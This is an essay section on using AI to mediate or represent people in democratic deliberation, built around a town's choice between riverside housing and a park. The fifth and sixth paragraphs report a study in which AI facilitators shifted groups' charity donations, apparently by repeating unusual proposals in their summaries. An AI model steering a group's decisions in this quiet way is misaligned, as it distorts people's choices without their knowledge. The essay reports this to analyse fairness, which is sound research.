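*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI mediator with human mediators in 75 groups. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The AI's statements were longer, although people still endorsed them more after the researchers accounted for length.

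The researchers measured how divided the groups were by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side of a question from the share on the larger side. This gap grew by about 8 percentage points after people used the system, which means the groups moved towards agreement. It didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. The shift may be due more to mediation than to AI, because groups also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement won.

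The team then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements had caused the changes. But the assembly had no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

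*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with letting people reason together freely. Tessler and colleagues reply that a good statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This reply works for a statement of opinion but doesn't help much with the riverside, where the town has to settle on one figure.

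A later test gives more reason for caution. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed, in groups of three, how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but most groups already agreed closely without one, so there was little room for improvement. The facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups with a facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points less than groups without one, depending on the facilitator's instructions.

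The transcripts suggest that facilitators did this by repeating unusual proposals in their summaries, which made the proposals seem more legitimate. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures need confirming. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, but speaking turns were no more evenly shared. A town therefore can't tell from residents' satisfaction whether an AI chaired a meeting fairly.

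### Sending an AI to speak for you

An AI could also represent each resident separately. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among priorities in AI safety. Everyone tried three methods and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Joining a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
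| Giving an interview to an agent that then joined the discussion | 6.9 |
| Giving an interview to a single AI that wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Nobody in the study talked to another person. When the researchers asked how an AI representative would compare with a discussion among humans, opinion was evenly split.

Participants also changed their own budgets more when they joined the discussion themselves, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but it fits the worry that people who send a representative to a discussion have less chance to change their own minds.

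AI agents that represent people can also give them unequal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the final budget closer to its user's wishes if the user told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the user's preferences as numbers. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models. Two residents with one agent each may therefore have unequal power if one writes better instructions or has a better model.

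### Adding up the answers

A town can avoid some of this by asking for a figure and applying a fixed rule. Suppose five residents want 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 per cent housing. If the town uses the average, the resident who wants 60 can claim to want 100 and raise the result from 50 to 58, closer to what she wants. If it uses the median, the same claim leaves the result at 40.

But the median doesn't reflect how much people care, so a resident whose home might flood counts the same as one who mildly likes parks. The designers of the Habermas Machine faced a similar choice, and had the system count people's rankings rather than add up the strength of their preferences. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that adding up strengths assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and may reward people who overstate theirs.

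The same paper suggests a way to include more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would look for agreement at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level.

However, combining answers in stages risks letting a minority decide. If each stage followed its majority, a proposal could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. That is 216 people out of 1,000, and the other 784 could all oppose it. The Habermas Machine makes this less likely by looking for broad agreement instead of a bare majority. A final vote of all the residents would reject such a proposal.

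### People who cannot reply

Some people have no say in these choices only because nobody asked them. A company that learns only from its users' ratings, for example, would not hear from non-users. In an earlier forum on AI chatbots, which Meta held with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, people who didn't use chatbots were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. The gaps generally narrowed after discussion because both groups moved towards each other, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024).

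Children can express some views now and will be able to answer fully later, if the town leaves them something to decide. People who aren't yet born can't answer at all. Somebody can speak for them, and an AI could do so, but nobody can check whether it represents them accurately. The Collective Intelligence Project tests whether models reproduce the views of different groups by comparing the models' answers with real survey answers, but no survey answers exist for the residents of 2126.

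What future residents want will also depend partly on what the town does now. People may be fond of whatever they grow up beside, whether riverside houses or a park. More people may live with the plan over a century than can vote on it today, but if the town gave future residents' imagined votes full weight, whoever spoke for them could outvote everyone else.

It is safer to rely on what almost anyone would want, such as dry homes, clean water and the chance to change things. The chance to change things is a reason to prefer the plan that is easier to reverse. A town can build on a park later, but it will rarely knock down houses to make one. This favours the park but isn't decisive, because families who need homes now also have a claim.

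### The argument for postponing

Some choices could bind people for much longer than a century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that would destroy its future, then take a long time to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything it can't undo. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill call this period the long reflection.

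Earlier generations were confident about moral views that most people now reject, such as that slavery was acceptable. People today are probably wrong about something important as well. A permanent choice made now, such as fixing one set of values for all future societies, could make that mistake permanent. If the future is very long, waiting uses up little of it. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses less than a billionth of the galaxies humanity could ever reach.

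MacAskill thinks a true long reflection is unlikely to happen. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he treats it as an ideal to approximate, and he points out the paradox that people may have to lock in some rules now, such as rules that protect free debate, to keep the future open. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse doubt that reflection alone would bring most people to the right values, and they see more hope in bargains between people who still disagree. If they are right, a long reflection could end with much the same disagreement, and people would still need a way to combine their answers.

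Delay also harms people who are alive now. If a postponed technology would cure a disease, patients who die before it arrives gain nothing from a long future. Ord's estimate doesn't count this loss. The loss is a strong reason to postpone only irreversible steps, and introducing a cure is rarely one.

Somebody also has to govern while everyone else reflects. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that preventing irreversible change everywhere would take something like a world government, which might never give up its power. This problem is serious for a worldwide pause but minor for a town that postpones a vote. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. An assembly would change who decides to wait, but somebody would still have to enforce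 the decision.

Finally, waiting for a decision also leaves a default in place. When the town never replies, the site stays vacant. Similarly, while the public debates how an AI should behave, the model keeps behaving as its developer decided.

### What a "not yet" option would need

A town can force residents to answer a question they don't understand, but many of the answers will be guesses. When voters guess about something permanent, other people bear most of the consequences, whereas a user who guesses about her own settings bears most of them herself.

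A version of the earlier formula for when an agent should ask shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the town has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the wrong plan today, a permanent mistake loses 10, and each year of delay loses 1. If a year of study would cut the chance of a mistake to 10 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss by (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2, which is more than the loss from delay, so the town should wait. If a second year would cut the chance only to 5 per cent, the reduction would be 0.5, and the town should decide after the first year. If the town could correct a mistake later at a loss of only 2, the first year of study would reduce the expected loss by 0.4, so the town should choose now and correct the plan if necessary.

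Delaying a decision helps only if people learn something in the meantime, so a "not yet" option needs a plan for getting new information, such as a flood survey, a trial or a deliberative poll.

A "not yet" option also needs a fallback that doesn't favour one side. Suppose 40 per cent of residents want houses, 35 per cent want a park and 25 per cent are unsure. If "not yet" leaves the site vacant, supporters of the park can join the unsure in voting for it, and "not yet" wins with 60 per cent. The result suggests that the town wants more time, although most of those voters have made up their minds. A temporary use that neither side wants to keep, such as a car park, would make this tactic less attractive.

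Beltoft and colleagues suggest rules that would help prevent endless postponement. Their constitution marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision includes the minority's wording alongside the main wording. To have a provision marked as contested, someone must show that the disagreement is about values, that it divides groups and not just individuals, and that it has survived informed discussion. The committee reconsiders contested provisions at scheduled reviews.

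Marking a provision as contested differs from answering "not yet." If people disagree because they lack information, they have the best reason to wait, but Beltoft and colleagues would not mark the provision as contested. If they still disagree about values after a full discussion, waiting may achieve little, and the town may do better to vote or look for a compromise.

An underdetermined provision is closer to "not yet", because it deliberately leaves a matter open until someone has to apply it. But a model still has to respond when a user raises the matter. For contested provisions, Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could present the range of reasonable views, follow the main wording or defer to a person. They think deferring is often right for high-stakes public services.

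In every case, the question should state who will decide at the end of the delay, on what date, and what happens if they still can't agree. It should also include a rule that whoever is in charge until then can't take steps that would settle the matter early. The riverside AI could help by warning residents if the council proposed to sell the land before the vote.
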